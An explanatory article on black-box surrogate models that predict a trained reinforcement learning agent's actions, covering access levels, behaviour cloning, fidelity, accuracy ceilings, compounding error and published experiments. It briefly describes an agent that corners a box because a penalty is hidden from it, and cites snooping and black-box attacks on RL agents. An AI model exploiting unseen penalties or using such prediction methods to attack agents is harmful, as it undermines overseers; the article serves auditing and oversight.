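# Predicting a trained reinforcement learning agent's actions from outside: black-box surrogate models and the limits of their accuracy

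## What is predicted, and what the predictor is allowed to see

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to increase that reward. A trained agent usually picks its actions with a neural network, and people can rarely tell from the network's weights what the agent will do next. A surrogate model is a second program that predicts the actions of such an agent, called the target agent. A black-box surrogate makes these predictions from a record of the target's past behaviour or from the target's responses to test inputs, without access to the weights or a ready-made model of the environment.

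The most obvious use for such predictions is to warn of harmful actions before they happen. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the example of a self-driving car that might run a red light to save time, where a forecast would leave time to intervene. They also note that a false alarm may lead an operator to shut down an agent that was about to do nothing wrong. Predictions also help people who work or travel alongside an agent, such as drivers who want to know which way a self-driving car will turn. Opponents can use them too. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019), in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, imagine watching an enemy aircraft's manoeuvres to plan an escape. An auditor may have to rely on behaviour alone when the owner withholds the agent's weights.

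### A box, a corner and some vocabulary

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a small test environment in which an agent moves around a grid and must reach a goal square, but a box blocks its way. The agent can push the box one square by walking into it, if the square behind the box is free, but cannot pull it. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently, while a slightly longer route pushes it to the right. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the scores on a 6×6 version as 45 for the short route and 43 for the longer one. A hidden penalty of 10 for cornering the box lowers the short route's score to 35, but the agent never sees that penalty. An agent that learns only from the visible score therefore has a reason to corner the box, and an observer would want to know this before the agent acts.

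The state is the full situation, including where the agent, the box and the walls are. An observation is the part of the state that the agent receives, which can be all of it. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) trained a network to predict other agents from their past behaviour, and some of those agents saw only a 5×5 window around their own square. The policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action, or into probabilities over actions. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations and actions from one run.

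*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book surveying the field, also describes the agent as having an internal state. The agent updates this state after each observation, and its policy uses the state to choose an action. The term covers everything the agent computes to choose an action, from neuron activations to an explicit plan. An agent with a memory may act differently on two visits to the same square, and an observer who sees only the current grid cannot tell why.

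### Next action, next L actions, event

The simplest task is to predict the next action, $a_t$, from the current state $s_t$ or from the trajectory so far. In the gridworld this means naming one of four moves.

A longer forecast covers the next $L$ actions, where $L$ is the horizon. Chung and colleagues write it as the distribution

$$P(a_{t+1:t+L}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

where the subscript $t+1:t+L$ covers every step from $t+1$ to $t+L$. They count such a forecast as correct only if every action in it is right, which is a hard standard. A predictor that gets each action right 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets five in a row right only 77% of the time.

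Often the exact moves matter less than whether something happens. Let $g(s,a)$ equal 1 when a named event occurs, say when the box is in a corner, and 0 otherwise. The task is then to estimate

$$P\big(g(s_{t+k},a_{t+k})=1 \text{ for some } k \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } L \mid s_t,a_t\big).$$

A predictor can be right about an event and wrong about the actions leading to it, or the reverse. For example, it may correctly predict that a box will end up in a corner but get the order of the steps wrong, or it may get four moves out of five right but miss the push. Accuracy is also a misleading measure for rare events. If the box lands in a corner after one state in a hundred, a predictor that always answers "no" is right 99% of the time but never identifies an event. Chung and colleagues therefore report the F1 score for events, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted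 events that occur) and recall (the share of actual events that are predicted).

### Why knowing the policy is not enough

Someone who has the whole policy can work out the agent's action in any given state. The action after that depends on the next state, and the environment decides that. For a single step ahead,

$$P(a_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s_t,a_t)\,\pi(a_{t+1}\mid s'),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $s'$ runs over the possible next states. The policy supplies only the second factor.

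Suppose a patch of ice in the gridworld makes a move fail one time in five, and the agent tries to step left. If the move succeeds, its policy is to go down next; if it fails, its policy is to try left again. The next action is then "down" with probability 0.8 and "left" with probability 0.2, although neither number appears in the policy. The probability of a whole trajectory is a product of factors, one from the policy and one from the environment at each step, and Murphy notes that the environment's factors are usually unknown. Chung and colleagues point out that with a perfect model of the environment as well as the policy, one could compute the exact distribution of future actions and would need no predictor. The result would still be a distribution because moves on the ice fail at random.

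Recorded trajectories offer a way around this. They show what followed each state, so a network can learn to predict later actions directly from the current state, without separating the agent's contribution from the environment's. However, the forecasts then depend on both the agent and the environment staying the same. If someone melts the ice, the five-step forecasts go wrong even though the agent's policy has not changed.

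### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access. With black-box access, an auditor can design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as activations or the probabilities from which the system samples its output. White-box access gives the auditor everything, including the weights. For a reinforcement learning agent, these levels don't specify whether the predictor can choose the situations the agent faces or only watch, or what access it has to the environment. The table shows the combinations of these two factors.

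| Access to the agent | No environment model | Learned world model | True simulator | Black-box? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive observation: recorded trajectories only | Fit a surrogate to the record | Run the surrogate in the world model | Run the surrogate in the simulator | Yes |
| Query access: the agent's action on chosen inputs | Fit a surrogate to chosen inputs too | Submit each predicted state to the agent as a query | Submit each simulated state as a query | Yes |
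| A copy that runs but cannot be read | Query it without limit | Run the agent itself through predicted futures | Run the agent itself; many runs give the true odds | Yes |
| Internal state at each step | Add activations or plans to the predictor's input | Combine them with simulated runs of a surrogate | The same, with true dynamics | No |
| Weights | Compute the action and activations for any input | Run the agent and read it at every predicted step | The same, with true dynamics | No |

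The last column concerns only the agent. A strictly black-box surrogate belongs in the top two rows and has no simulator, so it must learn any world model it uses from the same outside evidence. Researchers have often used the label more loosely. Zhao and colleagues compared earlier "black-box" attacks on reinforcement learning agents and found that the attackers lacked the agent's weights but had access to its training environment. This is a large advantage because it lets the attacker train a second agent on the same task.

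Passive observers also differ in what they can see. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) sorts eavesdroppers by the signals they can intercept: states alone, states with rewards, states with actions, or all three. Only an eavesdropper who sees actions can train an imitator directly. For the case with states alone, Inkawhich, Chen and Li train a network to predict the next frame, and the movement of the agent's figure between frames is a noisy indication of its action.

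Running an agent in a simulator, the middle row of the table, doesn't require access to its weights, only a program that can be run. The world model supplies a predicted state, the agent returns an action, the world model predicts what follows, and the loop repeats. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) runs robot policies in this way on predicted video frames. The world model's output must have the same form as the agent's input. If the agent works from camera images, the world model must produce camera images, which Chung and colleagues expect to be difficult for real driving. The world model must also predict the physics accurately. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) found that their learned video model preserved the ranking of robot policies and reproduced arm movements closely, but had trouble with realistic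 object interaction. The equivalent error in the gridworld would be to predict the agent's steps correctly but not what happens to the box.

With enough queries, query access is nearly as useful as a runnable copy of the agent, because the outsider can submit the predicted states one at a time. In practice, the difference depends on how many queries the owner allows and whether the outsider can reset the agent's memory.

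The owner usually decides which row an outsider gets. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies often restrict external evaluators of the most advanced AI models to queries. The same problem arises after an accident. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) follows three investigations of one incident, in which an AI financial assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider can examine the weights, and the firm that deployed it can examine the logs. The regulator sees only outputs, so it has to draw conclusions from a surrogate, with lower confidence in the result. The paper describes quantifying that confidence as an open problem.

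Auditors disagree about how useful queries are. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the answers come from the system itself and so show how it would behave. Casper and colleagues object that there are far too many possible inputs to cover, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. Both points seem right. Each answer from the box-pushing agent shows what that agent does, but an auditor can't learn how it acts when the box is near a corner without submitting a grid with the box there.

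### Behaviour cloning

The basic way to build a surrogate is behaviour cloning, which treats prediction as ordinary supervised learning. One collects trajectories, cuts them into pairs of situation and action, and trains a model to give the action when shown the situation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, state the simplest version. Given $n$ trajectories of $H$ steps each, choose from a class of candidate policies $\Pi$ the one with the lowest share of mismatches:

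$$\hat{\pi}=\arg\min_{\pi'\in\Pi}\ \frac{m_1(\pi')+\dots+m_n(\pi')}{nH},$$

where $m_i(\pi')$ is the number of steps in trajectory $i$ at which the candidate $\pi'$ would have chosen a different action from the recorded one. In practice people more often minimise the logarithmic loss, which penalises the model according to how little probability it gave to the recorded action. This suits neural networks better, and it yields probabilities instead of a bare guess.

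The method does not require the target agent to perform well. Foster and colleagues stress that the copied policy is arbitrary, so a surrogate can learn to push boxes into corners as readily as to keep them out. Their analysis does assume that $\Pi$ contains the target policy. This assumption fails if the surrogate sees only the current grid but the target's actions also depend on earlier ones. Because steps within a trajectory depend on each other, a fair test uses whole trajectories excluded from the surrogate's training data.

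Cloning copies an agent's behaviour without reproducing its mechanism. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) explains why input-output behaviour cannot uniquely determine a network's weights. In a common type of network, one can double a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights without changing the network's output for any input. The surrogate only has to match behaviour, so it can also be a decision tree or a short program.

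### Fidelity, and why the score is a poor substitute

Fidelity is the share of situations in which the surrogate and the target choose the same action. Adapting the definition that Jagielski and colleagues give for classifiers,

$$F_D=\Pr_{s\sim D}\big[\hat{\pi}(s)=\pi(s)\big],$$

where $D$ is the distribution from which the test situations come and $\hat\pi(s)$ and $\pi(s)$ are the two chosen actions. If the target picks its actions partly at random, even a perfect copy will sometimes disagree with it, so fidelity has an accuracy ceiling below 100%. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, exact agreement makes little sense, and Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, measure the average squared difference instead.

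Fidelity can vary widely with the choice of $D$. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, distinguishes fidelity on the states the target visits, on the states the surrogate would visit if it were in control, and on states somebody has picked out as interesting. A surrogate that matches six of seven moves on the way to the goal has a fidelity of 86% on that run, whether the miss is a harmless step or the push into the corner.

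A different measure is how well the surrogate performs the task. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report this separately, as the surrogate's total reward divided by the target's. In the gridworld, suppose the target corners the box for 45 points and the surrogate takes the detour for 43. The ratio is 0.96, close to perfect, even though the surrogate failed to predict that the target would corner the box, which was the only event of interest.

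High fidelity limits how far the surrogate's average score can differ from the target's. If the surrogate errs on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states the target visits, the chance of at least one error in a run of $H$ steps is at most $H\varepsilon$. The scores can differ only in runs that contain an error, and by no more than the full range of total reward, $R$, so the average gap is at most $RH\varepsilon$. This guarantee weakens quickly. With a 1% error rate and 50 steps, up to half the runs may contain an error. A matching score does not guarantee high fidelity, since very different policies can earn the same reward.

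Bewley cites an experiment in which decision trees copied car-driving policies. The largest trees matched the original policy's actions on more than 99.9% of unseen test cases, but medium-sized trees were about twice as effective at avoiding crashes. The medium-sized trees are the better choice for safe driving, but their safety record doesn't make them better predictors of what the original policy will do, and it might even hide that policy's faults.

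The crashes also show that once a surrogate acts in the agent's place, its own actions change the inputs it receives. For this reason, *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026), which fitted surrogates to language-model agents, warns that accurate test-set predictions do not show that a surrogate can replace an agent. A surrogate that predicts one action at a time from the real state avoids this problem, since each new observation returns it to the target's actual path. A surrogate that runs on its own for $L$ steps has no such correction, so an early mistake can carry it into states that the target would never have reached.

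## How accurate a predictor could be: limits that can be calculated

Some prediction errors are unavoidable. If an agent in a certain situation goes left 70% of the time, right 20% and up 10%, an observer who knows only the situation can do no better than to guess "left" every time and be right 70% of the time. Averaging this best guess over all situations gives the accuracy ceiling for naming a single action, often called top-1 accuracy:

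$$A^*=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\max_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big].$$

Suppose that in 60% of the situations an agent meets, it has one action it always takes, and in the other 40% it chooses among three actions with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. The best possible predictor always predicts the most likely action, so its expected accuracy is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88%. The remaining 12% is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could reach (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025, *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*).

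A perfect copy of the agent scores below this ceiling if it draws its own actions at random. In the mixed situations, the copy and the original agree with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54, so the copy's overall measured fidelity would be about 82%.

For a predictor that gives probabilities, the logarithmic loss has a floor, the conditional entropy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log_2\pi(a\mid s)\Big].$$

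In the example, this floor is 1.16 bits in the mixed situations and zero in the others, for an average of 0.46 bits. Only a predictor that gives the exact probabilities reaches it. A predictor that gives 98/1/1 in the mixed situations still gets 88% of its top guesses right overall, but its average loss is 0.81 bits because it is badly overconfident in those situations.

Someone who holds the policy can read off these probabilities. An outsider has to estimate them by seeing the agent face the same situation many times, and Ushio and colleagues show, for choices between two options, that using too few repeats underestimates the minimum error. If an agent chooses by a fair coin flip and an observer sees three of its choices, the more frequent action accounts for 75% of them on average, so the average estimated ceiling is 75% when the true one is 50%. With one observation per situation, the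 estimated ceiling is always 100%. With more repeats, the bias shrinks quickly where the agent strongly prefers one action, and slowly where the two are nearly tied. Passive observers of an agent that works from camera images will rarely see the same input twice, so they can't estimate the ceiling by counting.

### Hidden memory and hidden inputs

The ceiling depends on what the predictor sees as well as on the agent. If the agent acts on both a visible part $x$ and a hidden part $m$ of the situation, a predictor that sees only $x$ must give one answer for every value $m$ might have:

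$$A^*_x=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_a \sum_m P(m\mid x)\,\pi(a\mid x,m)\Big].$$

This ceiling can never exceed the ceiling for a predictor that sees both parts. Suppose that a third of the agent's fixed choices (20% of all situations) occur at junctions where it goes left on its first visit and right on its second. The agent's choices at these junctions aren't random, but a predictor that sees only the current grid can be right only half the time because the grid doesn't show which visit it is. The ceiling falls from 88% to 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 78%, and the entropy floor rises from 0.46 to 0.66 bits.

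A surrogate that receives the whole trajectory can count the visits and recover the lost ten points. This is a good reason to give a surrogate the agent's history even when the current state looks complete. History helps less when the hidden information comes from an unlogged sensor, unless the readings visibly affected the agent's earlier moves. Hidden information sometimes changes the action probabilities without changing which action is most likely. If the agent's memory shifts its odds between 90/10 and 60/40 in favour of the same action, hiding that memory from the surrogate leaves the best guess and the accuracy ceiling unchanged but raises the entropy floor.

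In image classification, Ushio and colleagues report an estimate of the minimum error that was higher than an existing model's error, which should be impossible. The estimate used repeated labels from people who saw shrunken images, but the original labels were collected differently. The dataset's makers took them from the search terms they had used to find the images before shrinking them, and people then only filtered out mistakes. A surrogate that exceeds its calculated accuracy limit should be checked in a similar way, because it may have had information that the calculation left out, or its developers may have trained it on the test data, as Ushio and colleagues suggest for classifiers.

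### Accuracy compared with a baseline

An accuracy figure also needs a lower reference point. If the agent goes up in 60% of all steps, a predictor that always answers "up" is right 60% of the time without having learned anything about when the agent does something else. Economists who study how well theories predict human choices have a measure for this, which *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) calls completeness. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) writes it as

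$$\text{completeness}=\frac{\text{Err}_{\text{baseline}}-\text{Err}_{\text{model}}}{\text{Err}_{\text{baseline}}-\text{Err}_{\text{best}}}.$$

With a baseline of 60%, a ceiling of 88% and a measured accuracy of 80%, the error rates are 40%, 12% and 20%. The predictor has closed (40 − 20)/(40 − 12) = 71% of the attainable gap. If the agent went up 79% of the time, always guessing "up" would give a baseline of 79%, and the same accuracy and ceiling would close only 11% of the gap.

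The measured improvement also depends on the baseline. Agents that walk down long corridors tend to repeat their actions, so the rule "same action as last time" might be right 75% of the time where "always up" is right 60%. Against that stronger rule, a surrogate with 80% accuracy closes 38% of the gap. To be fair, a surrogate should be compared with the best simple rule available, since an operator could use that rule without building a surrogate.

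### Several steps in a row

Accuracy over five steps has to be measured directly, because accuracy per step doesn't determine it. If each prediction were right with probability 88%, independently of the others, five in a row would be right with probability 0.88⁵, or 53%. But real errors tend to cluster. If the example agent stays in either fixed or mixed situations for five steps at a time, the probability is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7⁵, or 67%. Without any assumption about how the errors are distributed, it could be anywhere from 40%, if no five-step stretch contains more than one error, to 88%, if the predictions in each stretch are either all right or all wrong.

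These numbers apply to a predictor that sees each new observation before predicting the next action. If it must predict all five actions at the start, its maximum accuracy is lower whenever the environment is unpredictable. On the patch of ice, for example, the next action was uncertain even though the policy was fixed. Maximum accuracy can be higher for predicting an event than for predicting the moves, because many different routes may end with the box in the same corner.

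### When the surrogate runs on its own predictions

A surrogate can also make a long forecast by acting in the agent's place in a simulator or a learned world model. Once it strays from the target's path, it has no training examples to go by, so it is more likely to err again. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the run. If the surrogate disagrees with the target on an average fraction $\varepsilon$ of the steps when it sees the target's own states, and each step costs between 0 and 1, then over $T$ steps

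$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi)+T^2\varepsilon,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.01 and $T$ = 100, the extra cost can be as much as 100, which is every step of the run.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that this bound is tight and cites an exact formula from a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen. With the same numbers, the formula gives about 29 mistakes. It matches a sequence of two symbols in which one error flips all later predictions to the wrong symbol until a second error flips them back. The table compares this case with others that have the same 1% error rate on the target's own states.

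| What happens after an error | Expected wrong steps out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The surrogate sees the target's true next state | 1 |
| Predictions stay wrong until a second error cancels the first | 29 |
| Predictions stay wrong for good, with a 1% risk of the first error at each step | 37 |
| Predictions stay wrong for good, and the surrogate always errs on the first step | 100 |

The last row fits the 1% figure because $\varepsilon$ is an average over the run, and one certain error in 100 steps is 1%.

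Compounding matters less if the question is whether the whole forecast is right, because until its first mistake the surrogate visits only states that the target would also have visited. Foster and colleagues prove that the chance of at least one disagreement in a run is the same whichever policy is in control. If errors are independent and occur with probability 1% at each step, that chance is 63% over 100 steps. Free running makes the forecast worse after the first mistake, which matters to an operator who wants to know whether the agent will eventually reach a dangerous state.

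### DAgger

The usual remedy is to collect training data in the states the surrogate reaches, as in Ross and colleagues' DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). DAgger first clones the target from recorded trajectories. It then runs the clone, records the states the clone reaches, queries the target for its action in each, and retrains on all the data collected so far. After enough rounds, the bound on the extra cost becomes $uT\varepsilon$ plus a constant, where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the target takes over afterwards. If the target can always recover at a cost of 2, the main term for 100 steps and a 1% error rate is 2 instead of 100. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the states the surrogate visits, where the target's actions may be harder to predict than in the states the target visits.

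Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a human driver as the target. Ordinary cloning did not improve with more laps of data, because the laps were nearly all alike and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the clone never fell off the track. In a Super Mario game, the target was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so its clone often got stuck against one. These tests measured driving and distance travelled, not fidelity. A handwriting test, in which each guess at a letter used the previous guess, measured prediction directly. Training on correct previous letters gave 83.6% accuracy and DAgger gave 85.5%. The gain was small, perhaps because the previous letter was only a small part of the input.

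DAgger requires query access and somewhere to run the surrogate, so it is not available to a passive observer.

### How later work revised the quadratic bound

For a long time the quadratic bound seemed to show that recorded trajectories were a poor basis for long predictions. Foster and colleagues found that much of the problem came from the way researchers had analysed and trained the surrogate. The older analysis bounded the error rate per step and then multiplied by the number of steps. Minimising the logarithmic loss amounts to choosing the policy that makes the recorded trajectories, taken whole, most probable, and this limits the chance of any disagreement in an entire run. For a deterministic target and a finite class $\Pi$ of candidate policies that includes it, their results imply, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

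$$P(\text{any disagreement in a run})\le \frac{8\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded trajectories. The length of the run does not appear. With a million candidates, about 1,350 trajectories are enough to get 90% of whole runs right, with 95% confidence, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand. The Ross and Bagnell bound still holds for a given $\varepsilon$. The improvement comes from limiting disagreement over whole trajectories, not from a lower error rate per step.

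If the policy uses separate rules for each step, the class of candidates grows with the length of the run, so the guarantee depends on length again. If the target acts at random, the bound on the surrogate's shortfall in score shrinks only with the square root of the number of trajectories, so halving the bound takes four times the data. In the experiments, the shortfall of cloned policies did not grow with the length of the run for a simulated walker or an Atari game, but it did grow in a bracket-closing task, where longer strings required a more complicated target.

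The condition most likely to fail is that the class includes the target. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that when it fails, the error can again grow with the length of the run, even if some candidate in the class is close to the target throughout. A surrogate that sees only the current grid cannot represent an agent that counts its visits, so hidden memory may both lower the maximum accuracy at each step and make error grow with the length of the run again. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found this pattern in simulated control tasks where part of the state was hidden. The error of cloned policies grew strongly with the length of the run, and the error of policies trained with DAgger grew less.

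Noise in the record is another exception. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner who sees a policy with random actions mixed in but wants to match the policy without them. An observer would face this problem if an agent was recorded while it was still exploring and then deployed without exploration. If 10% of the recorded actions are random substitutes, only about 0.5% of 50-step runs are free of them. The paper proves that the number of runs needed can grow exponentially with their length, but that the growth is polynomial if the learner can make interactive queries.

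Continuous actions, such as steering angles, are harder still to predict. A surrogate will almost never match an angle exactly, so some disagreement is almost certain and the guarantee above is not useful. The surrogate's accuracy depends on whether small differences die out or grow. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that they can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in a physical system where the effect of any single nudge quickly fades. Their proof uses two possible systems, each with its own target policy, that cannot be distinguished using the recorded data. Any smooth, deterministic surrogate that imitates the recorded actions well will make at least one of the systems unstable. In a simulation of such a system, sending random commands or none at all eventually led to smaller errors than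 using any of the learned policies.

A learner that knows the system's dynamics can in principle avoid this problem, so a true simulator is more valuable for continuous actions than for discrete ones. Sufficiently varied recordings also help, as do surrogates that commit to several actions at once. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) finds that error can grow by a factor of up to $2^T$ in the worst case for a surrogate that uses only the current state, and by about $(k+1)^{T/k}$ for one that predicts $k$ actions at a time. Over 20 steps with $k$ = 5, that is a factor of roughly 1,300 instead of a million. A surrogate that acts on an older state instead of the current one gets the same reduction. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the physical system is itself unstable, no method that learns from recordings alone can avoid exponential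 growth.

### Actions that never appear in the record

Average accuracy reveals almost nothing about rare actions, and neither does a record in which they are absent. If an agent takes some action with probability $p$ at each step, the chance that it never does so in $n$ independent steps is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that leaves this chance at 5% or more is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

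*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the same formula and calculates that 2,995 trials without a failure are needed to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Medical researchers call the approximation the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug trials in which no patient had a suspected side effect.

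If an event never occurs in 50,000 observed steps, the upper bound on its rate is 3/50,000, or 0.006% per step. At that rate, ten million steps of deployment could include up to 600 occurrences. The true number may be zero, but lowering the bound to three occurrences would take about ten million observed steps without the event.

Steps from the same run are seldom independent, and this weakens the bound. Suppose the 50,000 steps come from 1,000 runs of 50 steps, and the agent takes the action only in runs that start with the box in a particular place. The evidence is then 1,000 independent runs, and the bound is 3/1,000 of all runs. Ten million steps make up 200,000 runs, of which up to 600 could be affected. If the agent takes the action at every step of those runs, that is 30,000 occurrences. A single run of 50,000 steps would provide only one observation of anything that stays fixed during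 a run. Dependence also matters when failures do occur. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), which includes road tests of self-driving cars, confidence in a failure bound depends on whether some failures directly followed others.

The rule also assumes that the observer chose the action before looking at the record. Someone who looks first and then asks about whichever actions are missing needs a larger bound. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) treats the general problem. A simple correction for 20 possible actions divides the 5% by 20, which roughly doubles the bound to 6/50,000. All of these calculations also assume that the agent will meet the same mix of situations in deployment as it did under observation.

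### Limits of information and limits of learning

Prediction error can come from missing information or from incomplete learning, and each needs a different remedy. *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017) illustrates the difference with stock prices and planets. Even the best model based on past prices will predict a stock's price poorly, because past prices contain only a small part of what moves it. The known features of a planet's motion, however, are enough to predict it well.

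Suppose a surrogate that sees only the current grid predicts 75% of the visit-counting agent's actions. Of the 25 percentage points of error, 12 come from the agent's random choices, 10 from its hidden memory, and 3 from the surrogate's failure to learn. A larger network or more recordings of the same kind could recover at most those 3 points, but adding the agent's history to the input would raise the maximum possible accuracy by 10 points.

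In practice nobody knows these shares in advance. If accuracy on unseen trajectories still rises as the training data grow, the surrogate has more to learn. If accuracy has levelled off, the inputs may be missing information, or the model may be too simple for the agent. Trying a more flexible model on the same inputs, and then the same model on richer inputs, helps to separate these causes. Accuracy can also level off because the record lacks certain situations, as with the kart driver's near-identical laps. Rare actions can be missing too. An agent that pushes the box into a corner once in 50,000 steps on average has a 37% chance of producing a 50,000-step record with no such case, and that record may look no different from one produced by an agent that never does it.

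In an intermediate case, the record contains the information but no practical method can extract it. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, in principle, the data are enough to keep error from growing with run length, even when the class leaves out the target. For one simple family of sequence models, however, they prove under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can remove that growth entirely. An agent's random choices can be another example. Computers usually produce them with a deterministic generator that starts from a number called a seed, so anyone with the program and the seed could predict the example agent perfectly. A long enough record may be consistent with only one seed, but if the generator is cryptographically strong, nobody knows a feasible way to find that seed, so an outside observer's accuracy is still limited to 88%.

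## Experiments with neural predictors trained on recorded behaviour

In 2019, Zhao and colleagues trained neural networks only on recordings of an agent's play and predicted its next action correctly up to 97% of the time in simple games. Their experiments are an early example of strictly black-box prediction. They assumed no knowledge of the agent's weights or training method, and no access to its training environment. They recorded 500 episodes of play by agents that had finished learning and no longer explored, then trained a network to predict an agent's next action or its next ten. The games were Cartpole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and the Atari games Space Invaders and Pong.

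### One network for one agent

The predictor is a sequence-to-sequence network, a design commonly used in machine translation. Its three branches process the agent's past observations, its past actions and its current observation. The two history branches contain recurrent layers, which carry information from one step to the next. For the Atari games, image-processing layers first compress each 84×84 image. The network copies each branch's output once for every future action, adds the three outputs together, and converts the sums into predicted actions. All ten predictions therefore use the same information, without any observations from the steps in between.

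To choose the history length, Zhao and colleagues briefly trained networks with histories of up to 50 steps and kept the length that scored best on held-out data. Cartpole needed 50 steps, but two were enough to predict the next action in Pong, which they took as a sign that the Pong agent relied only on recent observations. The table gives their results for agents trained with DQN (deep Q-network), a standard algorithm. The last column shows how often ten predictions in a row would be right if each were as accurate as the next-action prediction and errors were independent.

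| Game | Next action | Next ten actions, as reported | Ten in a row, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 93% | 83% | 48% |
| Space Invaders | 86% | 82% | 22% |
| Pong | 97% | 97% | 74% |

Zhao and colleagues do not specify whether the ten-action figure counts individual actions or whole sequences. If it counts whole sequences, the Space Invaders result is remarkable, because whenever the first action was right, the other nine would all have to be right about 95% of the time. It seems more likely to be an average over individual actions, which would easily explain the fall from 86% to 82%. In that case, the figures are little guide to how often an entire forecast was correct, which is the standard Chung and colleagues apply.

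The paper also omits how often each agent took its most common action, so there is no baseline against which to judge its accuracy. In Cartpole, the two pushes are equally strong and the cart has to stay near the middle, so a successful agent must push each way about equally often, and a constant guess would be right about half the time. Predicting the opposite of the last push might do much better. In Pong, predicting that the agent will repeat its last action might also score well, because the paddle often has little to do while the ball travels away.

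The highest achievable accuracy for predicting the next action is probably close to 100%. A DQN agent estimates the value of each action and, once exploration is off, normally takes the one with the highest estimate, so its choices are not random. The missing 3 to 14 percentage points would then reflect incomplete learning by the predictor or agent inputs it didn't receive. Space Invaders was the hardest game to predict, which Zhao and colleagues tentatively attribute to more complex interaction between the agent and its surroundings.

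The test may also have been easy. Zhao and colleagues shuffled the collected data and held out a tenth, but it is unclear whether they held out whole games, as a fair test requires, or short stretches. They reset the game's random seed for every episode but did not say whether its value changed. If it did not, a deterministic agent would play the same game each time it had the same opening. Even a clean split would test the network only in situations that this agent usually gets into. Zhao and colleagues suspected that their network was inaccurate in states it had not observed.

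### One network for many agents

A network trained on one agent's behaviour has to be trained from scratch for each new agent. ToMnet, the network in *Machine Theory of Mind*, instead learns from a large population how agents of a certain kind tend to behave, and can then adjust its predictions to a new agent after a few episodes. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn.

ToMnet has three parts. A character network takes the agent's past episodes, converts each into a vector, and sums the vectors to summarise what sets this agent apart. A mental-state network takes that summary and the current episode so far, and estimates what the agent is doing now. A prediction network takes the summary, the estimate and the current state, and outputs probabilities for the agent's next action, which object it will eventually reach, and where on the grid it will spend its time. ToMnet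 is given the whole grid and all the agent's actions, but not the agent's rewards, weights or any label identifying it.

The simplest test used agents that ignored their surroundings and chose among five actions with fixed probabilities. The researchers drew these probabilities from a known distribution, so one can calculate the best possible prediction. If an agent has taken a certain action in $k$ of $n$ observations, the probability that it will do so next is

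$$\frac{\alpha+k}{5\alpha+n},$$

where a small $\alpha$ means that most agents strongly favour one action. With $\alpha$ = 0.01, a single observation raises the probability of a repeat from 20% to 96%. With $\alpha$ = 3, it rises only to 25%, and five observations of the same action bring it to 40%. ToMnet learned to approximate these values. How much an extra episode helps therefore depends on how the population varies, and a network trained on one population made worse predictions about another.

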